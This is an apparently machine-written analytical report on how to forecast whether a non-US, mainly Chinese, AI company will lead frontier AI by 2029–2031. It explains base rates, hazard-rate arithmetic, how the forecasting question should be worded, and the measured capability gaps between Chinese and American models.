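# Estimating the chance that a non-US company leads frontier AI in three to five years

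## The question, the companies and the basic ideas of forecasting

In January 2026, at an AI summit in Beijing, the moderator Li Guangmi asked a panel drawn mostly from China's main AI laboratories how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates the discussion. Liu, in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models as putting the chance "below 20 percent". This report widens the question to companies from every country except the United States.

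The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached at a given time. The leading developer is the company whose best model is the most capable by a stated measure on a stated date.

Governments want the answer because they treat AI capability as a matter of national security. The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, and the value of that policy depends on how much it lowers the chance that Chinese companies catch up. Chinese officials worry about American models. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT could make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (2026).

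A non-US AI company has already surprised investors. Hardly anyone had heard of China's DeepSeek before early 2025, when its success wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*).

How the leading company releases its models matters a great deal to people who work on AI safety. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two forms of Anthropic's strongest model. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that need the model's abilities in those fields must apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Many Chinese developers instead publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers cannot recall these copies. If a company with that policy took the lead and kept the policy, vetting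 applicants would do little to keep the most capable model from people who want to misuse it. It is uncertain whether a company would keep publishing the weights of its best model after taking the lead.

### The developers in December 2026

Three American companies lead frontier AI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Google introduced its strongest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and has since added Gemini 4 Neon, a cheaper model close to the same level. According to the Chinese commentator 祁 (2026, *美国大模型为何再度领先？*), these three companies fill essentially all of the top ten places on the combined index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, and the best Chinese model is 12th.

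That Chinese model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. In October, before Artificial Analysis changed its tests, the model scored above OpenAI's and Google's best models of the time (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund, a firm that trades using mathematical models. In September, it released V4.1-Flash, the smallest model in a new family, and said a larger V4.1-Pro would follow (DeepSeek, 2026). An October update brought the small model closer to the frontier, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*.

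Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, spun out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and raised $560 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. It released its current flagship, GLM-5.4, in November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

The other three are large technology companies with older businesses to draw on. Alibaba, which runs online shops and a cloud computing service, makes the Qwen models. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on top of them, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, makes Doubao, the most used AI assistant in China. Doubao has 155 million weekly users, according to 虎嗅网's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026). Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, also trains its own models and recently hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist.

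This list is incomplete. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the food-delivery firm Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi, and argues that this breadth is an advantage because China would still be competing if one or two of them failed. Since only one company can be in first place on a given date, the companies' separate chances of leading add up, and a forecaster who considers only DeepSeek will underestimate the total. Gul also suggests that no single Chinese company may ever overtake the Americans on every measure, and that different ones may lead in different abilities. ByteDance, for example, is already among the leaders in video generation. China could therefore do very well without any Chinese company becoming the leading developer.

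All of these companies need the same four ingredients to train a frontier model:

- **Chips.** Training runs on many thousands of specialised processors working together, and the processing power available to a developer goes by the name of compute.
- **Researchers.** They choose the model's design and training methods and decide which experiments deserve the compute.
- **Money.** Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned at the Beijing summit that without new ideas a developer could spend "one or two billion" on a larger model and get very little back.
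- **Data.** Developers need terabytes of text and, increasingly, records of how a capable model works through a long task, including its failures and corrections.

### Base rates, reference classes and hazard rates

Forecasts of this kind often use three statistical terms, which can be explained with the example of a washing machine. Suppose a family wants to know whether their five-year-old washing machine will break down within three years. They ask their neighbours and learn the history of 50 similar machines that were still running at the age of five. Of these, 18 broke down before they reached eight.

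The 50 machines are the reference class, the set of past cases judged comparable enough to count. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred among them, which was 18 times in 50, or 36 percent. This is the family's starting probability.

The hazard rate describes the same history year by year. It is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Seven of the 50 machines failed in their sixth year, which is 14 percent. Six of the remaining 43 failed in the seventh year, and five of the remaining 37 in the eighth, again about 14 percent each time. With a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance of a breakdown within *n* years is

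1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

For *h* = 0.14 and three years this gives 36 percent, which agrees with the count. Adding 14 percent three times would give 42 percent, which is too high because machines that fail in the first year are no longer running in the second. The hazard rate is useful because it can also be applied to other periods. Over five years the same 14 percent gives 53 percent, so a forecast for "three to five years" can change a good deal depending on the year chosen.

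The family still has to decide which machines are comparable. If only eight of the 50 are the same make as theirs, and one of those broke down, the breakdown rate for that make is 12.5 percent. Those eight are more like the family's machine, but one more breakdown among them would have doubled the rate. Statisticians call this choice of group the reference class problem, and there is no formula for making it. A sensible family would look at both rates, then adjust the estimate for what they know about their own machine, such as a new rattle.

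### Why forecasters start from past frequencies

Most people work in the opposite order, starting with the rattle and never getting to the other 50 machines. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated this habit in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told one group of participants that some personal descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. Each participant then judged how likely it was that a given description belonged to an engineer. When people had no description, they used the proportions correctly. One description contained nothing relevant to the man's profession, so the right answers were still 30 percent and 70 percent, but the median answer in both groups was 50 percent because the useless details led people to ignore the proportions.

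Kahneman later called this remedy the outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out, while the inside view builds a forecast from the particulars of the case. *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) illustrates the difference with a team in Israel, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum. The members, one of them an expert on curricula, expected to finish in about two years. When Kahneman then asked the expert about comparable teams, the expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The work took eight years. A single story proves little, but this one shows how a person can know the relevant frequency and still not use it in a forecast.

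Firmer evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005) found that simple statistical rules that extended past trends did better than the experts as a group. Tetlock then helped run a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies, with thousands of volunteers. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock, 2016) found that less than an hour of training made forecasters 6 to 11 percent more accurate than an untrained control group. Forecasters who reported looking for comparison classes, as the training taught, tended to score better. But the training also covered other techniques, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the outside view.

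These results apply to AI, but less reliably. Most of the tournament's questions had answers within a year or so, and the record for longer periods is poor. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that the accuracy of the experts in the earlier study fell towards chance at about five years, the far end of the period Li asked about. A sceptic can add that AI has no close precedent, and that a frequency taken from aircraft or computer chips may be irrelevant to language models. That is a good reason not to stop at the base rate, but a weaker reason to skip it, because the inside view has no better record over five years and changes much more with the news.

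AI has seen such swings in the past half-year. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, and by mid-September it had fallen to ninth. A new Moonshot model scored near the top in October, and by December commentators in China were asking why the Americans had pulled ahead again. A forecaster who relied only on the latest ranking would have revised the estimate sharply each time, even though the forecast was for a date still years away.

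### What a probability means for a single event

A forecaster can meaningfully give a 20 percent chance that a non-US company will be the leading AI developer on a given day in 2030, even though that day will come only once. The figure describes the forecaster's state of knowledge, not a frequency such as the share of washing machines that break down. A person who gives the event 20 percent should be as confident of it as of drawing a red ball from a bag that holds one red ball and four white ones.

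No single outcome can show such a figure to be right or wrong, because events with a 20 percent chance do happen. What can be checked is a forecaster's whole record. If someone has given 20 percent to a hundred different events, about twenty of them should have occurred, and forecasters with this property are called calibrated. Calibration alone is not enough, since a person could achieve it by quoting the base rate every time, so researchers usually score each forecast with the Brier score:

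(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecast of 20 percent scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does. Forecasters can expect the best score when they state the probability they believe. Someone who believes 20 percent can expect an average score of 0.16 if they say so, but about 0.18 if they say 5 percent to sound more certain.

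A number is also more useful in practice than a phrase. On the Beijing panel Yao Shunyu called the chance "quite high", but no later event could count for or against that answer, and no one could use it to decide how much to spend. If a foreign company taking the lead would cause a loss of $100 billion, for example, a government might consider a programme that costs $15 billion and would prevent that loss. At a probability of 20 percent the expected loss is $20 billion, so the programme is worth funding, but at 10 percent the expected loss is only $10 billion, which is less than the programme costs.

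### The order of work

An estimate for AI follows the same path as the one for the washing machine, with more steps because the terms are less clear.

1. **Word the question.** "Most advanced company" could refer to the best public model, the best unreleased one or the largest revenue, and these can have different answers on the same day.
2. **Measure the gap.** The forecaster needs to know how far the followers are behind now, and whether the distance is growing.
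3. **Find a starting probability.** It comes from earlier technologies, from how often and how quickly a follower in another country took the lead.
4. **Adjust it.** Chips, electricity, researchers, money and government policy may make AI different from those earlier cases, in either direction.
5. **Combine the parts.** The adjustments overlap. A shortage of chips, for instance, already shows up in the measured gap, and a forecaster who subtracts for both will count it twice.
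6. **Update.** New models and new rules arrive every month, and it helps to write down beforehand which of them would move the number and by how much.

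## Wording the question: what counts as leading, as non-US, and when

Li's question in Beijing didn't specify how to tell which company is the most advanced, when it has to be in front, or what makes a company Chinese. The same beliefs about AI can lead to very different probabilities, depending on how these points are defined.

Vague wording has already caused expensive disputes on prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens. During the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics but did not audibly sing. One market, Polymarket, counted this as a performance, while another, Kalshi, read its own terms more strictly, according to the law firm Steptoe. Traders had put more than $47 million into Kalshi's market on who would perform. Both companies also offer contracts on whether a Chinese AI model will rank first, and the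 rules of those contracts differ too.

### Choosing a measure

In the week of 13 to 19 July 2026, Moonshot's new Kimi K3 was first, third, ninth or tenth in the world, depending on the ranking. Three of these places come from Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. Arena scores models from the votes, with separate boards for different kinds of work. IT之家's weekly summary of the boards, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), lists K3 as first at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website), ninth on general text and tenth at coding overall. K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) cited the front-end result and said K3 had "all but erased" the American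 lead. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was first on the front-end board and K3 was second, IT之家 reported.

The choice of leaderboard also affects which American company ranks first. In mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on Arena's text leaderboard and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh. But Claude Fable 5.2 was first in front-end coding and on the leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps (IT之家).

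People who write forecasting questions like Arena scores because they are public and change every week, but the scores record which answers users prefer, which is not quite the same as capability. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led the text board with a score of 1,503, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In November the much newer Claude Fable 5.2 entered the board with the same score, and Kimi K3 ranked above its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ordinary conversations may be too easy to separate the strongest models. Stanford HAI also summarises research by Singh and colleagues, who argue that developers can test several variants of a model privately, which biases the comparison, and that training on Arena-style data raises scores on Arena-style tests.

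A capability index combines results from many benchmarks, so one popular skill or a pleasant writing style has less influence on it. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. The AI Index, by contrast, reports that American and Chinese models have "traded places" at the top several times since early 2025. In its own Arena figures for February 2025, however, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1,400 points and OpenAI's o1 scored 1,405, so the Chinese model was close behind but not ahead. People therefore disagree about whether a Chinese model has ever led, even though the scores are public.

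Revenue and user numbers measure commercial success, which can differ from capability. Anthropic charges $40 for a million tokens (short pieces of text) written by Claude Fable 5.2, and DeepSeek charges $0.60 for a million from V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek would have to sell about 67 times as much text to earn the same amount, so its revenue could stay low even if its models became much more capable. User numbers can overstate capability. Doubao is popular, but ByteDance's best entry on the front-end board in early August was 19th.

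There is a good argument for counting unreleased models. A government worried about cyberattacks or about AI that speeds up AI research would want to know what companies have in their laboratories, not what they sell. But outsiders learn about these models only when a company chooses to describe them, and nobody can compare them on a common scale, so a question about them might never have an agreed answer.

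### Leading at some time or at the end

Two forecasters who agree about the future of Chinese AI can still answer 33 percent and 9 percent if one estimates the chance of leading at any time in the next four years and the other estimates the chance of leading on the last day of that period. The following example uses invented rates to show how.

Suppose an American company leads at the start. Whenever an American company leads, a Chinese company takes the lead at a rate of 0.10 a year. Each Chinese spell in the lead lasts one year on average, so spells end at a rate of 1 a year.

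For the chance of leading at some time, only the first takeover matters. The washing-machine formula, applied in monthly steps, gives

1 − (1 − 0.10/12)⁴⁸ ≈ 33.1 percent

As the steps become shorter, the result approaches 1 − e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718, λ is the takeover rate and T is the number of years:

1 − e^(−0.10 × 4) = 1 − e^(−0.4) = 1 − 0.670 = 0.330, or about 33 percent

For the final day, the forecaster must also allow for Chinese companies that take the lead and lose it again. Let *p* be the chance that a Chinese company leads at a given moment. Takeovers raise *p* at a rate of 0.10 × (1 − *p*), and the ends of spells lower it at a rate of 1 × *p*. These balance when *p* = 0.10/1.10, or 9.1 percent. In other words, ten years of waiting come before each year in the lead, so a Chinese company leads for one year in eleven. Because *p* starts at zero, it takes some time to get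 there. With μ for the rate at which spells end, the full formula is

*p*(T) = λ/(λ + μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)T))

After four years this gives 0.0909 × (1 − e^(−4.4)) = 0.0909 × 0.988 = 0.090, or about 9 percent.

| Years from the start | Has led at some time | Leads on the final day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 percent | 8.8 percent |
| 4 | 33 percent | 9.0 percent |
| 5 | 39 percent | 9.1 percent |

Li's phrase "in three to five years" could also mean leading at some time between the end of year three and the end of year five. At the same rates, the chance that a Chinese company is already leading at the end of year three is 8.8 percent. If none is, the chance that one takes the lead in the next two years is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18.1 percent. The chance that a Chinese company leads at some time in that window is therefore 8.8 + 0.912 × 18.1, or about 25 percent.

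A forecaster might instead require a lasting lead, such as six unbroken months. If spells end at a constant rate, 61 percent of them last that long, because e^(−0.5) = 0.61. Takeovers that lead to such a spell therefore happen at a rate of about 0.061 a year. The spell has to begin in the first three and a half years to reach six months in time, so the chance is roughly 1 − e^(−0.061 × 3.5), or 19 percent.

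Leads in AI have sometimes been short. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Google DeepMind took first place with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025 and OpenAI took it back with o3 on 16 April, according to Epoch AI. If every Chinese lead lasted 16 days, the chance of leading at some time in four years would still be 33 percent, but the chance of leading on the last day would be about 0.4 percent. If the first takeover were permanent, both would be 33 percent. Asking about leading "at any time" therefore gives the same chance for a brief success as for a lasting change, which is a serious weakness for anyone planning policy.

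Requiring a lasting lead comes closest to what most people mean by leadership, but someone has to choose how long it must last. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* excludes wins on narrow tasks and asks for a lead that remains after "routine leaderboard updates", without giving a number of days or weeks. Asking who leads on a fixed date avoids this choice. The date can look arbitrary because a release one day later could change the winner, but this could help either side. If nothing is special about the date, the probability also equals the share of time around then that the forecaster expects a non-US company to lead.

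### Deciding which companies are non-US

Google DeepMind shows why the question needs a rule for nationality. It began as a London start-up and kept its headquarters there after Google bought it in 2014. If its headquarters made it British, a non-US company would already have led the capability index in the spring of 2025 and Arena's text board in November 2026. Hardly anyone who asks whether America will lose its lead means this. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is based in California and controls the money, the chips and the decision to release a model.

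Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom, so a forecasting question that relies on its data can miss Gemini models. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks who will train a model using at least 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The organisers filter Epoch AI's table for entries whose country "is exactly" the United States to find American models, and for entries with "none of" it to find the others. A Gemini model listed under both countries passes neither filter, so it would be left out even if it were the largest model in the world.

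If the question used majority ownership instead, ByteDance, the Beijing company behind Doubao, might not count as Chinese. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told the US Congress in 2023 that global institutional investors owned about 60 percent of ByteDance, with the founder and employees holding the rest. Ownership can also change, and private companies need not disclose their shareholders.

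Classifying a model by where it was researched or trained also causes problems. A large developer can divide the work on one model between laboratories in several countries and need not disclose how. Manifold's question *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China* depends on where the computers are. If Alibaba trained a model in a data centre in Malaysia, the training run would not count, although few people would call the model Malaysian.

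A company's nationality can become unclear when it moves. Manus, which makes AI agents, started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. HeyGen, which makes AI videos, started in Shenzhen and is now in Los Angeles. For a question about China, a forecaster would have to decide whether Manus is still Chinese. The wider question about non-US companies doesn't require that decision, because Manus is non-US either way. Only moves into or out of the United States matter, such as HeyGen's, and a rule based on present headquarters would count HeyGen as American.

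### The rules of four existing questions

Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* pays out if a Chinese company's model has the highest score on Arena's text board "at any point" between April and the end of 2026, so leading for a few days would be enough. New models are especially likely to score too high by chance for a few days, because their first scores rest on few votes. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max entered the text board in fifth place in the summer with 1,496 points from 3,327 votes. By November it had 1,484 points from more than 40,000 votes, although chance may explain only part of the drop. Polymarket names eleven companies that count as Chinese, including ByteDance, and judges others by a vague test of headquarters, ownership and activity in the "Chinese technology ecosystem".

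Polymarket also uses Arena scores without style control, an adjustment that keeps answers from scoring higher because they are long or neatly formatted. The historical comparison in Stanford HAI's AI Index uses scores with the adjustment. A forecaster who uses past gaps from the AI Index to price this contract is therefore combining scores calculated in two different ways.

Kalshi's contract for 2026 covers a similar period and also removes style control, but Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?* shows that the winner must be alone in first place by rank. Robinhood's *Will a Chinese AI model reach #1 this year?* shows that the 2025 version specified "Rank (UB)", which places a model behind another only if the whole margin of error around its score lies below the other's. In November Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points, give or take 10, and Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520, give or take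 5. These ranges overlap, so the two would share first place. If Carbon had been Chinese, it would have satisfied Polymarket's rule and failed Kalshi's older one. The 2026 listing mentions only "Rank", so it is unclear how large a lead has to be. It makes an exception for ties among Chinese models in first place, but does not cover ties that include an American model. It also does not define what makes a model Chinese.

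Another Kalshi contract, *TOPMODEL*, avoids several of these problems. It uses the ranking at 10:00 a.m. US Eastern time on a stated date and breaks ties by score, then by number of votes, then by earlier release. But each contract concerns one named model, so it cannot cover unannounced models, and a forecast for 2030 is mostly about those.

In 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked a question with a lower threshold, *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by*. It asked whether a Chinese organisation would reach Arena's overall top three within a year, and DeepSeek did so when R1 ranked third in January 2025. Ranking third is weak evidence about the chance of ranking first. The question's nationality test is the clearest of the four, but it is very broad. An organisation counts as Chinese if it meets any one of three conditions: it has its headquarters in mainland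 China, does most of its language-model work there, or has at least 50 percent mainland ownership or control. A similar test for every country would make Google DeepMind British by headquarters and American by ownership.

In *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked forecasters on Metaculus, a site that does not use real money, whether a Chinese lab would join a certain group. Membership depended on training compute, according to a related Metaculus question that Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* copied. In April 2023 the members were OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. The threshold was probably about a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4, since Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023) used that figure and opened and resolved on the same days as dschwarz and will_aldred's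 question. Their question resolved as "Yes" in May 2024, but a company can train a very large model without training the best one, and the Epoch Capabilities Index had an American leader throughout.

### A recommended wording

The most useful question combines a broad index with a fixed date and a simple rule about headquarters:

> On 31 December 2029, will the publicly released AI model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index belong to a company whose ultimate parent has its main headquarters outside the United States?

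Forecasters should answer it again for 31 December 2030 and 31 December 2031, giving three probabilities for the period Li asked about. A few details need settling in advance:

- **Public release.** Anyone in the developer's main markets can pay for the model, use it free or download it. Claude Fable 5.2 qualifies. Claude Mythos 5.2, which requires an application, does not. This choice favours non-US companies somewhat, because one of them could come first while American companies keep stronger models for selected customers.
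- **Scores.** The model must be available by the date, but the ranking is the one published 90 days later. Testing takes time, and Epoch AI's list of American and Chinese models had no index score for Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6.
- **Narrow leads.** The highest central estimate wins, even if the margins of error overlap, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. An exact tie with an American model counts as "No".
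- **Headquarters.** The main headquarters is where the parent company's top managers work on the date, wherever it is registered. Google DeepMind is therefore American, ByteDance is Chinese and Manus's move to Singapore makes no difference.
- **A replacement index.** If Epoch AI stops publishing its index, the Artificial Analysis index takes its place. If both have ended, three experts named in advance decide by majority vote.

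## Measuring how far behind the followers are

Forecasters need to know how much time separates two models, as well as which one scores higher. The usual method is to find when the leader reached the follower's current score. Kimi K3, for example, came out on 16 July 2026 and scores 157.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex set a record of 156.2 on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 158.6 on 5 March. The American frontier therefore passed K3's score between those dates, so K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind at release.

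This distance is the backward-looking gap. Progress shows up only when a company releases a model, so analysts can turn the range into one figure in several ways. A straight line between the two OpenAI models gives 4.9 months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) prefers to fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the time between the lines. One unusually good release affects a trend line less, but a trend line is also slower to show a real change of pace.

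The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. It equals the backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, only if the follower covers the distance as fast as the leader did. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the best Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, scored a little above an OpenAI model from September 2024, so the backward-looking gap was about seven months. No Chinese model scored above o3 until Kimi K2.5 in late January 2026, so the forward-looking gap was more than nine months. The forward-looking gap measures how long an American advantage will last, but most published figures are backward-looking because those don't require a forecast.

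The gap also depends on the day it is measured, because a backward-looking gap grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model. On 1 September, K3 was still the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data, and its gap with GPT-5.3 Codex had grown from 5.3 months to 6.8. Journalists mostly write about the gap when a new Chinese model comes out, which is when it is smallest.

### Item response theory

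A pupil who gets 60 percent in a hard exam may know more than one who gets 80 percent in an easy one. Item response theory, developed for school and psychological tests, accounts for this by estimating exam difficulty and pupil ability together. Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both apply it to AI, with models as the pupils.

For the ECI, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and each model has a single ability *C*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

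1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability *C* equals a test's difficulty *D* should score 50 percent on it. The slope *a* determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A computer searches for the values of all three that best reproduce the known scores. Epoch AI then sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Models need not take the same tests, but each needs results from at least four. New results can change the points of older models, because the whole calculation runs again.

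The formula also shows why a gap in raw percentages can be misleading. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a follower with an ability of 150 scores 50 percent and a leader with an ability of 155 scores 73 percent. If both gain 15 points of ability, the follower scores 95 percent and the leader 98 percent. The gap in scores falls from 23 percentage points to 3, although the leader is still 5 points ahead in ability.

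CAISI uses a simpler version that estimates a difficulty for each question or task and leaves out the slope. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In CAISI (2026), GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

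Both methods reduce a model to one number, which is convenient but hides uneven abilities. A model can be close to the frontier in programming but far behind it in mathematics.

### The published measurements

Epoch AI compared Chinese and American models on the ECI for each day from 2023 to about the end of 2025. On average, the Chinese models were seven months behind. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. Epoch AI counts two models as equal if their scores are within one point, so a stricter rule would give somewhat longer lags.

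CAISI found a similar gap with different tests. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results in May. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, whereas DeepSeek's own results showed it matching models that were two months old. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it.

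The figures from Stanford HAI's AI Index look much smaller. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 Arena points, or 2.7 percent, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*. In May 2023 the American lead had been more than 300 points. A difference in Arena points can be turned into an expected share of users' votes:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.556

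Users should therefore prefer Claude in about 56 of every 100 comparisons, excluding ties. The 2.7 percent figure doesn't translate into a win rate, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's score without changing any predicted win rate, and the same lead would then be 1.6 percent.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, also reports the gap as a percentage. The gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over a year and fell to 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that it was about 3 percent by October. Chinese models improved quickly in these months, but if the underlying tests have a maximum score, part of the fall may have come from both countries' models approaching it.

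Chinese models have not moved steadily closer to American ones on the ECI, which has no maximum score. The table uses Epoch AI's September scores to show how the two compared on the days five important Chinese models came out. The lag is the time between the Chinese model's release and the release of the latest American record holder it had matched or beaten.

| Release date | Chinese model | American leader that day | Points behind | Lag in months |
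|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | o3-pro | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | GPT-5.5 Pro | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

Kimi K3 recovered about half the ground Chinese companies had lost since the summer of 2025, but they had been closer before. The scores could be off by two or three points either way, so the difference between 3 points and 5 could be due to chance.

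A lag measured in months can shrink even when the follower is no closer in capability, because it also depends on how fast the leader is moving. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6 points a year before companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and has risen by 14 points a year since. A five-point gap meant a lag of ten months at the old pace and means a lag of a little over four months at the new one.

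### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was by far the largest open-weight model at the time, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that the "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that the gap, which most people had put at six to eight months, was now "a matter of weeks" (Flanders-China).

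Benchmark results supported this view. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Independent tests also put K3 close to the top. On the Artificial Analysis index, it scored between Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks old, and Fable 5, which was five weeks old. This is a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, by scaling01's calculation.

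The same analyst then estimated K3's ECI at 155.5 from the first available results, which gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI later put the score at 157.3, still between the same two OpenAI models, so the range did not change. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

The two indexes give different results mainly because they contain different tests. Agent tasks and short programming problems, both strengths of K3, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index by scaling01's count. People choose that index's weights by hand, while the ECI uses the data to calculate how much each benchmark reveals about general ability. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks also suited K3. Of these, 24 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the handling of very long documents.

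Cybersecurity was a weak point for Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests that the British and American government institutes ran together. In the first, ExploitBench, a model receives known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and tries to build attacks that use them. K3 scored 32 percent and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models averaged 20.

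The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned partly from Claude's answers, which contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests.

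These results have limits. The institutes switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so they measured abilities that ordinary customers cannot use, and K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone. The weakness may also be temporary. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai has since reported that, in its own tests, its newer GLM-5.3 beat every other model on CyberGym, another test of finding and exploiting flaws.

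Several commentators took positions between the two extremes. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, estimated that the gap had shrunk from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five months. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* agreed that China had caught up but still put Anthropic and OpenAI slightly ahead. Axios pointed out that both companies were already building stronger models.

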